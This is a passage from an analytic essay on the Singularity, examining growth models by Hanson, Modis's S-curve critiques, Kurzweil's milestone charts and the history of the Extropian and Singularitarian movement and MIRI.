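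The result depends heavily on the formula. In the simple sum, industry arrives in two steps, the first speeding up growth about fifteenfold and the second about fourfold. If the next change matches the second step, output would double every four years, which would be remarkable but much less bizarre. Hanson preferred the other formula partly because he found the 58-year mode hard to interpret. But when he refitted both formulas to the data up to 1900, the simple sum gave 35-fold growth for the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred formula gave only 22-fold.

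In the preferred formula, today's growth is also the middle of a slow transition. Output would eventually double every 6.3 years, or grow by nearly 12% a year, and the industrial mode would overtake the older part of the economy in 2020. There is no sign of this acceleration, and Roodman found that growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern.

By 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson was using 15 years as the industrial economy's steady doubling time. Farming had sped up growth 250 times and industry 60 times, so the next economy might double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The printed range fits the older 6.3-year doubling time better.

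His dates are even less precise. If industry multiplies output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the growth of animal brains gives 2072, and another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In the May 2000 version, Hanson found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but by December he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" one might come.

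Separate modes may not exist. Hanson's curves miss the data by less than 2% on average, while his best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, misses by 10%. But each of his curves has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only two or three, so one would expect his curves to fit more closely.

Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* proposed a test against prehistory. Many archaeologists had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which his model doesn't allow for. He expected growth to have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was in full swing, and he welcomed new evidence of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than anyone had thought. The spears do count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but they don't favour Hanson over his main rivals, because a hyperbola also accelerates smoothly. He also now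 expected the change to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry, whereas his preferred formula had made it much sharper.

The model also predicts that within a century or so the economy will start doubling every month or faster, and that this shift will take no more than five years. One reader objected that "within a century or so" is not much of a prediction, since most people who heard it will be dead by then. The predicted speed of the shift is a much bolder claim than the date, but nobody can check it until growth starts to rise.

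Hanson's account explains how growth could jump without a sudden event to cause it. Suppose a new sector makes up a millionth of the economy and doubles every year, while everything else doubles every 15 years. After eleven years, the whole economy is still growing by less than 5% a year. Ten years later, it is growing by nearly 50% a year, though neither part has changed its pace. Hanson therefore suggests looking for activities that were already growing at the new rate before the change. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. This clue is useful in hindsight, but he adds that fast-growing activities almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them.

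### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he helped found, Yudkowsky complained that people mash separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He divided the ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The school of accelerating change, which includes Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The event horizon school, which is Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. The intelligence explosion school, which is Yudkowsky's own, starts from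 Good's idea. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress surges until it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099 is predicting what the event horizon school considers unpredictable. They are also assuming that machines will improve themselves no faster than people improved them, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim. That claim also conflicts with the strong event horizon claim, because it forecasts what superhuman minds will do.

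He also rejected an old Extropian definition of the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow, which is the midpoint of an S-curve. He objected that the definition doesn't explain why that moment matters. The same objection applies to "phase transition" unless the writer says what changes and why.

### What would jump?

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in a quantity, such as the magnetisation of iron, brought about by a condition such as temperature. Writers about the future use the comparison to describe a change in the law of growth, a limit on prediction, or the arrival of a new kind of actor, each of which needs a different measurement.

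The growth rate of world output is the quantity to watch for a change in the law of growth. Some growth models contain something like a critical point. In one such model, output is proportional to Kᵅ, where K is everything people can accumulate by investing, such as machines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes α = 1 as a "knife edge" between slowing growth and a race to infinity.

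If an economy's K starts at 1 and grows by 5% a year at first, its growth rate keeps falling when α is 0.9, stays at 5% when α is 1, and keeps rising when α is 1.1, making K infinite after 200 years. After 20 years, K is 2.6, 2.7 or 2.9 in the three cases, a difference economists could easily miss in real data. After 100 years, it is 58, 148 or 1,024. Crossing the critical value of 1 therefore transforms the eventual outcome but has little effect over the next decade, so economists would be late to confirm the change from growth statistics.

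For AI, a claim of a phase transition would also have to specify which feedback loop has passed the threshold. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop in which AI improves software from loops in which it improves chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and it could speed up AI progress before any effect appeared in world economic output.

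A limit on prediction would make forecasts less accurate. One could test for it by recording how many years ahead forecasters do better than a simple extension of past trends, and whether that number falls sharply. A sharp fall would not show that prediction had become impossible, because the forecasters might just be bad at it. But if forecasts made before the change were still accurate after it, the strong claim that prediction becomes impossible would be false. Yudkowsky illustrates that claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play as well as it does, though even a beginner can predict that it will beat another beginner.

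People can predict freezing with a thermometer only because they have watched water freeze many times, so it is an odd image for unpredictability. Someone who had seen water only between 5 °C and 50 °C would have little reason to expect it to turn hard. People facing a change that happens once are in a similar position, and this is the better part of the comparison. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has used the rival image, the event horizon, to say that the takeoff is already under way.

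If the phase transition is the arrival of a new kind of actor, the natural measure is how much research, invention and decision-making happens without people. That amount might rise slowly from zero, with no abrupt change. A reasonable threshold would be when removing the people no longer slowed the work.

Damien Sullivan objected in the 1998 debate that such actors already exist (his message appears in Finney and colleagues). He had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, yet firms build them, and a chief executive's decisions draw on far more thinking than one mind could do. He concluded that, as far as superhuman accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already". His objection applies more to Heylighen's global brain than to Vinge's forecast, because a web that coordinates people resembles a firm or a market. Firms still depend on human minds for their thinking.

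### Farming and industry as precedents

If the Singularity is a change in the law of growth, Hanson is right that it has precedents. Farming and industry each sped up growth by a factor of about 60 or more, and people living before either change would have found the later growth rates preposterous. Both changes are also precedents for a limit on prediction, though weaker ones, since a forager could hardly have foreseen a city.

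After the shifts to farming and then industry, people still did the thinking, with the same kind of brain that foragers had. Industry did change how people think together, and Hanson suspects that networks of scientific specialists made it grow so fast. But people made the inventions and decided how to use them. A machine that took over that work would have no precedent in farming or industry.

Hanson expects the next jump to come from machines that do human mental work. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he thinks cheap substitutes for human labour could transform the whole economy, whereas even radical nanotechnology would mainly affect manufacturing, which is less than a tenth of American output. People could build such machines much faster than they can raise and educate workers, and the machines would get cheaper as computing did. He thinks the most likely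 kind within a century is a copy of a human brain running on a computer, and he argues that matching people at most mental tasks would be enough for very rapid growth. World output might then double every few weeks without the superhuman minds that Vinge's argument requires.

This makes the precedents less useful for predicting the size of the jump. If the next change replaces human thinkers and the last two did not, there is little reason to expect growth to speed up by the same factor of 60 to 250. It could speed up far more, or far less if a shortage of something other than labour holds it back.

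Hanson's longer series includes one change in who does the thinking. In the era he lists before the human economy, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The human population then doubled about every 230,000 years, roughly 150 times as fast. This is the closest parallel to what Vinge had in mind, and Vinge made the same comparison without numbers. But Hanson warns that the two rates are not directly comparable, because one measures brain size and the other measures population.

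## The case that growth levels off

Vinge, Kurzweil and Hanson disagree about when growth will next speed up and by how much, but all three think it probably will. The technical sceptics think the acceleration is ending or has already ended. Their strongest case combines two arguments. The first is that no physical quantity grows exponentially forever, and since an S-curve looks exponential at first, we would see a long exponential record whether a slowdown was near or far off. The second is that research seems to get harder as it goes on. Anyone who extends the curve therefore needs a reason to think the limit is far away.

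### How long an S-curve can hide

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a professional forecaster, has argued against Kurzweil for two decades that growth levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates how quickly an S-curve falls behind the exponential it resembles at the start. When the S-curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential exceeds it by a proportion p/(1 − p). The gap is 11% at a tenth of the ceiling, 33% at a quarter and 100% at half. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15%, which occurs at 13% of the ceiling.

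He gives American oil as an example of an S-curve that looked exponential for a long time. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted cumulative production about as well as an S-curve did, although by 1951 the total had already reached a fifth of the ceiling of his fitted S-curve.

An S-curve can also give a good forecast. When AIDS was spreading exponentially in the United States and some people feared for humanity's survival, Modis fitted an S-curve to the deaths up to 1988. On that curve, AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths and nearly reach that share by 1994. Deaths did level off near that share in the mid-1990s, before effective drugs brought them down.

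His other ceilings have been less accurate. He thought that Internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72% of the population, but more than 90% of Americans now use it. American oil output fell by nearly half between 1970 and 2008, then more than doubled by 2024 because of fracking. The worst case is world population, to which he fitted two S-curves. The curve for the twentieth century levels off at about 9 billion people. The curve that starts at the time of Christ levels off around the year 2700 at 1,750 billion, give or take 75%. Both curves fit their data, but their ceilings differ by a factor of nearly 200.

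Modis suggests that further S-curves might carry the population from the lower ceiling towards the higher one. This is very close to Kurzweil's claim that a new paradigm takes over when an old one is exhausted. Modis replies that such a series of small S-curves lies inside a larger one, which also levels off. Growth must level off eventually in a finite world, but this argument doesn't establish when it will.

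From the histories of oil, microchips and population, he estimates that once a trend begins to have a serious impact on society, it can grow at most about 14-fold before it stops. Computing is a counterexample. Intel's 386 chip had 275,000 transistors in 1985, when personal computers were already changing offices. Ten years later, its Pentium Pro had 5.5 million, 20 times as many, and transistor counts kept growing for decades.

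### Twenty-eight milestones

Modis had earlier looked for the S-curve of history as a whole. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 13 lists of major events, including the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" and a list by the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. The lists contained 302 dates, which he grouped into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the Internet in 1995.

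He wanted to know how much complexity each milestone added, but nobody knows how to measure that directly. So he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all 28 are about equally important, then

added complexity = constant/(years until the next milestone)

A milestone that lasts 50 years before the next one arrives has therefore added twice as much as one that lasts 100.

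Modis plotted these values against the milestone number (1 to 28) rather than the year. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the slope of a logistic. The bell curve peaks at milestone 27.89, or about 1990, and after that the milestones come at longer and longer intervals. The next three gaps are 38, 45 and 69 years, and later gaps run into thousands of years. Under this fit, people born in the 1940s live through the only period in the history of the universe when one lifetime can include three milestones.

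Modis preferred the bell curve because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70% against 30% for the exponential. These figures are how often chance alone would produce a worse fit if the curve were true, not the probability that the curve is right. Neither is low enough to rule out its curve. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis conceded that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously.

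The table compares the latest gaps, in years, with the gaps that his fitted constants imply.

| Gap | Actual | Exponential | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |
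| Internet to the next milestone | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

The exponential fits the two oldest of these gaps better. The only sign of a slowdown is the 45-year gap before the Internet. If Modis had put the personal computer of the late 1970s after the transistor, as Kurzweil does on his chart, that gap would have been under 30 years and matched the exponential.

Calling this growth "exponential" is also misleading. If each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, infinitely many milestones fit into the 25 years after 1995. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, with a finite-time singularity around 2020. Nearly twenty years after the original article, Modis noted in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones the trend implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. Their absence is good evidence against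 the hyperbola but little evidence against Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, which he calculated from the price of computing using a curve that never reaches infinity.

Modis then expected the next milestone around 2033, but in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) he decided that it had arrived in 2023, in the form of AI. The last gap is therefore 28 years, which is between the two forecasts and somewhat closer to the bell curve's. It is also much shorter than the gap before it, so by his own count the milestones are getting closer together again.

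He refitted the bell-shaped curve to 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, using 128 events, of which ChatGPT supplied 25. The peak now falls at milestone 13.7, between the Internet (13) and AI (14). Dated the way he dated the first peak, this is around 2015. His estimate of the turning point has therefore moved about 25 years later in the 23 years between the two studies. He considers the two results compatible and expects the next milestone around 2050. An earlier preprint, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, had placed AI at the start of the decline, but in the 2025 paper AI adds slightly more complexity than the Internet did. When he applied his method to another writer's list of 13 transitions in evolution, the peak came out at 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few points there were, but a peak in 1860 would put the telephone,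 the aeroplane and the computer in the period of decline.

The idea that a single curve describes all development since the big bang was doubtful from the start. Korotayev (2024) finds in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that cosmic development slowed for billions of years, so the acceleration occurred only in later history.

Modis also has a physical argument for a peak in complexity. Coffee is simple to describe when cream floats on top or is fully mixed in, but the swirls in between are complex. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, suggests that society may be at the swirling stage. However, a cup of coffee left alone becomes uniform, whereas the Earth receives new energy from the sun every day. Nobody has a way to tell how well mixed a society is, either.

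His argument from population is better. He finds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his peak in complexity. A newborn takes roughly that long to start contributing. Slower population growth would then mean fewer new ideas, as in the population equations, unless machines do the work that the people never born would have done.

### The complexity brake

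In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that progress would slow, without relying on fitted curves. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045.

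Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that science would understand the brain in time for the singularity Kurzweil forecast, because of what they called the "complexity brake". As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more and more specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complicated ways. In the passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, whose billions of transistors are identical. Evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, so understanding one may not help much with the next. They were no more hopeful about building intelligence from scratch, because the AI programs of the time were narrow and brittle.

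Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome that specifies it is fairly small. The genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million, and he attributed roughly half of those to the brain. Since the brain has trillions of connections, he concluded that most of it must consist of repeated patterns. On software, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also recalled that halfway through the human genome project, critics complained that only 1% was finished. If the finished share doubles every year, it grows from 1% to 100% in about seven years.

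Kurzweil's genome argument proves less than he wanted. A short description can produce something that is very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. A genome also works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry does much of the building in ways the genome doesn't specify. The genome project repeated one well-understood operation billions of times, and faster machines help with that sort of task far more than they help people think of a theory.

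Allen and Greaves's assumption that people must understand intelligence to build it is weaker. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. The general point has held up well, since engineers have built large language models and still can't explain much of what goes on inside them. The complexity brake may slow neuroscience without much delaying human-level AI.

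AI research itself could slow down if each improvement in the models takes more work than the last and the supply of researchers, human or machine, doesn't keep up.

### Innovations per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, tried to show in 2005 that innovation was already slowing. He took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology, counted how many came in each decade, and divided each count by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and then fell. By 2005 it was about the same as in 1600, and he expected it to fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. As a check, he also looked at American patents per head, which peaked in 1915.

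Dividing the number of innovations by population measures how many innovations each billion people produce, but not how fast technology is changing. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so that rate could have fallen by half while the number of innovations each year more than doubled. The falling rate does support the sceptics' claim that innovations get harder to find.

The list is also open to question. Kurzweil called it arbitrary. The futurist John Smart argued that much recent innovation happens inside machines, where the people who compile lists don't notice it. Historians may also need decades to recognise what mattered, which would make any recent period look less innovative than it was. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed tracking capabilities instead, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. That would be an improvement,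 since anyone can check a speed or a price, but someone would still have to choose which capabilities to track.

Patent counts no longer support Huebner's case for a slowdown. In 1915 the US patent office granted about 43,000 patents, including some to foreigners, or 0.43 per thousand Americans. In 2019 it granted about 167,000 to American residents alone, or 0.51 per thousand. The average patent may now be worth less, but patent counts were never a good measure of innovation. Robert Gordon's figures on American productivity are better evidence of a slowdown.

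### The chart that points to now

Kurzweil's best-known picture of acceleration is his chart of milestones since the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards today.

The chart is a log-log plot, meaning that both axes are logarithmic. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples rather than equal numbers of years, so the stretch from 10 to 100 years ago takes up as much room as the stretch from 100 million to a billion. Suppose events happened 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps after the first three are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each of these three events is ten times closer to the present than the one before, and the gap after it is ten times shorter, so the points lie on a straight line. The present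 doesn't appear on the chart because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in his 2006 essay "The Singularity Is Always Near" that such a chart would point to "now" whenever anyone drew it. To test this, the table shows the dates Modis published in 2002 as seen from 2000 and from 1800.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Years before 2000 | Years before 1800 |
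|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and the wheel | 2,470 | 4,907 | 4,707 |
| Democracy, Buddha | 997 | 2,437 | 2,237 |
| Zero and decimals | 901 | 1,440 | 1,240 |
| Renaissance | 316 | 539 | 339 |
| Industrial revolution | 123 | 223 | 23 |

Someone drawing this chart in 1800 would not have known about the last gap. The other four gaps shrink towards 1800 much as they shrink towards 2000, so that chart would also have seemed to show history accelerating towards a climax in its author's lifetime.

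Kelly is right about the chart as people normally read it, but it could in principle point to a later date. If milestones were converging on 2045, a chart drawn in 2000 should flatten out for events less than about 45 years old, because they would still be at least 45 years before the end point. Only two or three events are recent enough to show this, and people find them the hardest to choose. Alexander claims that the trend in economic growth was different, and that a Roman who extended it would have got the early twenty-first century, just as a Victorian would. A date that stayed the same whenever people calculated it would be a real forecast, although the dates from population data have changed.

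The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen the events on his chart arbitrarily. The biological events, for example, run from mammals to primates, apes, the human family, the genus *Homo*, *Homo sapiens* and modern *Homo sapiens*. Each group is a smaller part of the one before, so the dates are bound to crowd towards the present. A similar list for the house cat shows the same crowding, which does not imply that cats are approaching a singularity. Mammals appeared about 200 million years ago, carnivores about 50 million, the modern cat family about 11 million, the genus *Felis* about 3 million, and the domestic cat about 10,000 years ago.

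Kurzweil answered the charge of arbitrary selection with a second chart in his 2005 book, which combines 15 lists from what he described as independent sources. The lists fall along the same line. But Modis recognised the data from two of his own articles. He says only 12 of the lists were independent. Of the other three, one was Boyer's, which had arrived without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another was Modis's own, and the third was the average of the other lists. The 12 included an assignment that a biology professor had posted for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates.

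Even 12 separate lists may share a bias, since people alive today wrote all of them. In a 2006 paper, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up his own list of events, in which each gap is about half the one before and the series converges around 2040. He then suggested that the pattern might arise because individuals and societies give about the same amount of memory to the last 50 years as to the 100 before that and the 200 before that. Important events would then seem to crowd towards the present to people in any century, even if the events had happened at a steady rate.

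Modis raised the same doubt in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. In 2025 he answered that a few of the greatest milestones should be remembered, and that his fit depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which are too recent for people to have forgotten. This is reasonable for printing or the steam engine, but it doesn't address the risk that people will include too many milestones from the last 50 years. The position of his peak depends on those years.

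The chart is therefore fair evidence that change is faster now than in the Stone Age, though population figures show this more reliably. Even if many early events have been forgotten, the Stone Age can't plausibly have been as eventful as the twentieth century. But the chart can't be used to date the Singularity or to tell whether change is still accelerating. Kurzweil and Modis used largely the same milestones, yet Kurzweil found a curve about to explode and Modis found one at its peak.

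### Telling the curves apart early

A better test is to watch a measured quantity's percentage growth rate, which rises on a hyperbola but falls from the start on an S-curve. If a quantity on an S-curve doubles every two years early on, its doubling time lengthens to 2.2 years at a tenth of the ceiling, 2.7 years at a quarter, and four years at the turning point, halfway to the ceiling. Someone who could measure the change from 2 to 2.2 years would have about six years' warning of the turning point. Most economic data are too noisy for this, but prices of computing or scores on a fixed set of tasks might be good enough.

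Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that a switch from one steady exponential to a faster one looks like faster-than-exponential growth while it is happening. An observer would have to wait to see whether the growth rate became steady again.

A falling rate in one technology may only mean that another is about to take over, as Kurzweil would expect. Modis predicts that as his larger S-curve nears its ceiling, new generations of a technology will replace one another more quickly, and each will add less than the one before. Kurzweil also expects new paradigms to arrive more quickly, so the test between them is the size of the gains. If each new generation of chips or AI models adds as big a percentage gain as the last, in less time, Kurzweil is right so far, and if the gains shrink along with the intervals, Modis is.

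A limit on funding may also be visible long before growth slows. Suppose a technology keeps improving at a steady pace only because its budget rises by 50% a year, while the world economy grows by 3%. A budget that starts at 1% of world output would equal all of it in about twelve years, so the growth must slow before then unless the technology itself makes the economy grow faster or research cheaper. Fitting an S-curve to the technology's past performance would not reveal that date.

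## The movement around the idea and the charge that it is a religion

Modis and Allen criticized the curves, while other critics were more interested in the people who believed in them. By 2006 the movement around the Singularity had a statement of principles, an institute, a conference and a wealthy donor, and several writers thought it resembled a religion.

### Extropians and Singularitarians

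The movement grew out of the Extropians, on whose mailing list Vinge met his critics in 1998. According to *The Extropian Creed*, Max More and his friend T. O. Morrow published the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988, printing 50 copies. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy, which Extropians wanted to increase, as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. One of the founders recalls in Roots of Progress that two graduate students started the Extropy Institute "with no money", before Silicon Valley donors gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement.

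The Extropians had customs that were easy to mock. The Observer (1995) described their greeting ("Upward and Outward!"), a handshake in which two people link hands and reach upwards, and members who took optimistic new names. One of these members, Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity.

Yudkowsky wanted the word "Singularitarian" to refer to activists. According to the Alignment Forum, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. In March 1999 he launched a mailing list, and the announcement, headed *LIST*, described Singularitarians as people interested in bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end.

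At 20, Yudkowsky already saw that people might confuse the Singularity with religion. He insisted that it was a "natural, non-mystical" event, and explained that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. He wrote that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an Armageddonist, not a Singularitarian. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share the fate they expected for the rest of humanity, so nobody could seek a private Singularity. But he named another of his principles "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, and in it he held out the hope of "life without bound, without end" for every human being. He acknowledged, however, that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of us and might break us up for spare atoms.

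### The institute, the Summits and the university

In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The Atkinses provided the first money, according to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute's official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began developing a programming language for this purpose but abandoned it in 2003. Between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He turned from how to build such a machine to how to make it safe.

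Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became the institute's best-known donor when he matched $100,000 of other people's gifts in the winter of 2005–06. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, updated in April 2026, lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, has given $1,631,447.

The institute, Thiel and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit in 2006. A Stanford University programme organised the first one and the institute co-sponsored it, according to the institute's director, Tyler Emerson (Fight Aging!, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). Admission was free, and there were about 1,800 seats (Upcoming, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, 2006). In 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498, and more than 800 people came (Forbes, *The Transhumanists*, 2009).

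The programmes in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* are more varied than one would expect from a sect. Speakers discussed driverless cars, personal genomics and a mouse that regenerates tissue, and the organisers also invited opponents. The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough" in 2006. In 2008 Kurzweil debated the science journalist John Horgan, who called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" that year.

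Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, founded Singularity University in 2008, and it opened at a NASA research park in California in 2009. It taught students and executives about fast-moving technologies but awarded no degrees. Its corporate partners included Google, Cisco, GE and Nokia. In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit and the Singularity Institute's name. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that he would use the money to expand technical research. The next month the institute, the group most worried about an intelligence explosion, dropped "Singularity" from its name and took its present one.

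### From the Summits to the AI companies

The movement's best-documented link is to DeepMind. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit, in the year they founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, whose fund became an important early investor. Legg has said that he formed his views on the future of AI after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, before he co-founded DeepMind.

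Tallinn spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits. He was another early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Thiel was among the backers that OpenAI announced in 2015. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Other links are weaker. Chris Olah, later a co-founder of Anthropic, appeared at the 2012 Summit with a group of young people on Thiel's fellowships. In 2011 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, joined a phone call in which Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed the institute with Tallinn. GiveWell decided the next year not to recommend the institute. These records show that both men had contact with people from the movement, but not that the idea of the Singularity influenced their views.

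Yudkowsky is probably not pleased with the result. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that companies like these are on course to kill everyone.

### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

The best-known jibe against the movement is "the rapture of the nerds". In some Protestant teaching, Christ will lift believers bodily to heaven in the Rapture and leave everyone else behind. The phrase comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod. The SF Encyclopedia notes that a character in it calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow, who had spoken at the first Summit, and Charles Stross used the altered version as the title of their 2012 comic novel.

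The philosopher John Gray makes the same charge at length. In *Black Mass* (2007), he argues that modern revolutionary movements took over the Christian myth of an end to history and replaced God with human action. *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) applies a similar argument to science. Gray describes Victorian researchers who looked for proof of life after death, and Bolsheviks who hoped science would abolish death. The Bolshevik Leonid Krasin believed scientists would one day revive the dead, and he helped preserve Lenin's body. Gray places Kurzweil in this tradition.

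Gray's history gives us good reason to be suspicious of anyone who promises an end to death or conflict. It is less useful against the claim that machines will surpass people, because the Bolsheviks' failure to change human nature is weak evidence about what engineers can do with computers.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes a closer comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), between popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others and ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. These texts include the Book of Revelation and two Jewish works, 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch, written after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE. The table lists the main parallels.

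| | Ancient texts | Books about AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers rule, and the faithful suffer | Minds depend on slow, forgetful, mortal bodies |
| What is coming | God replaces this world with a perfect one | Intelligent machines spread through the universe |
| What happens to people | The faithful receive bodies that never decay | People move their minds into machines |
| Why it is certain | God has decided it | Evolution and technology lead there |

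The first two rows are fairly weak evidence of a religious origin, because anyone who hopes for a great improvement, including people who campaign for clean water, thinks that something is wrong now and that something better is coming. The third row is much more specific. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon copying a living brain into a computer piece by piece, and suggested that future minds might simulate the past accurately enough to bring back the dead, which strongly recalls the resurrection.

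Geraci also thought such promises brought researchers prestige and helped them raise money. The movement's history partly supports him, since Thiel and Tallinn gave money to people who told them the stakes were enormous. But researchers who sincerely and correctly believed this would have told donors the same thing.

Some people around the movement now use religious language literally. The New Statesman (2025) quotes Thiel as saying that regulating AI "hastens the antichrist", and its reviewer complains that a debate supposedly about code and microchips keeps straying into eschatology, the study of last things. *EA as Antichrist* summarizes Thiel as believing that the Antichrist will promise peace and safety but create a stagnant world state, and that AI is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. These are openly Christian ideas about politics, but neither Vinge's argument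 nor Kurzweil's depends on them.

### Kurzweil and death

Critics who call the movement a religion point mainly to Kurzweil's hope of defeating death. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Their plan has three stages, which they call "bridges". Diet, supplements and existing medicine keep you alive until biotechnology can slow ageing, and biotechnology keeps you alive until tiny robots can repair your body from the inside. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that he was taking 250 supplements a day.

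The plan depends on "longevity escape velocity", the point at which each year of research adds at least a year to the time you can expect to live. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach it around 2030. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about two years between 2000 and 2019, or five to six weeks per year. Progress would therefore have to speed up about tenfold within a few years.

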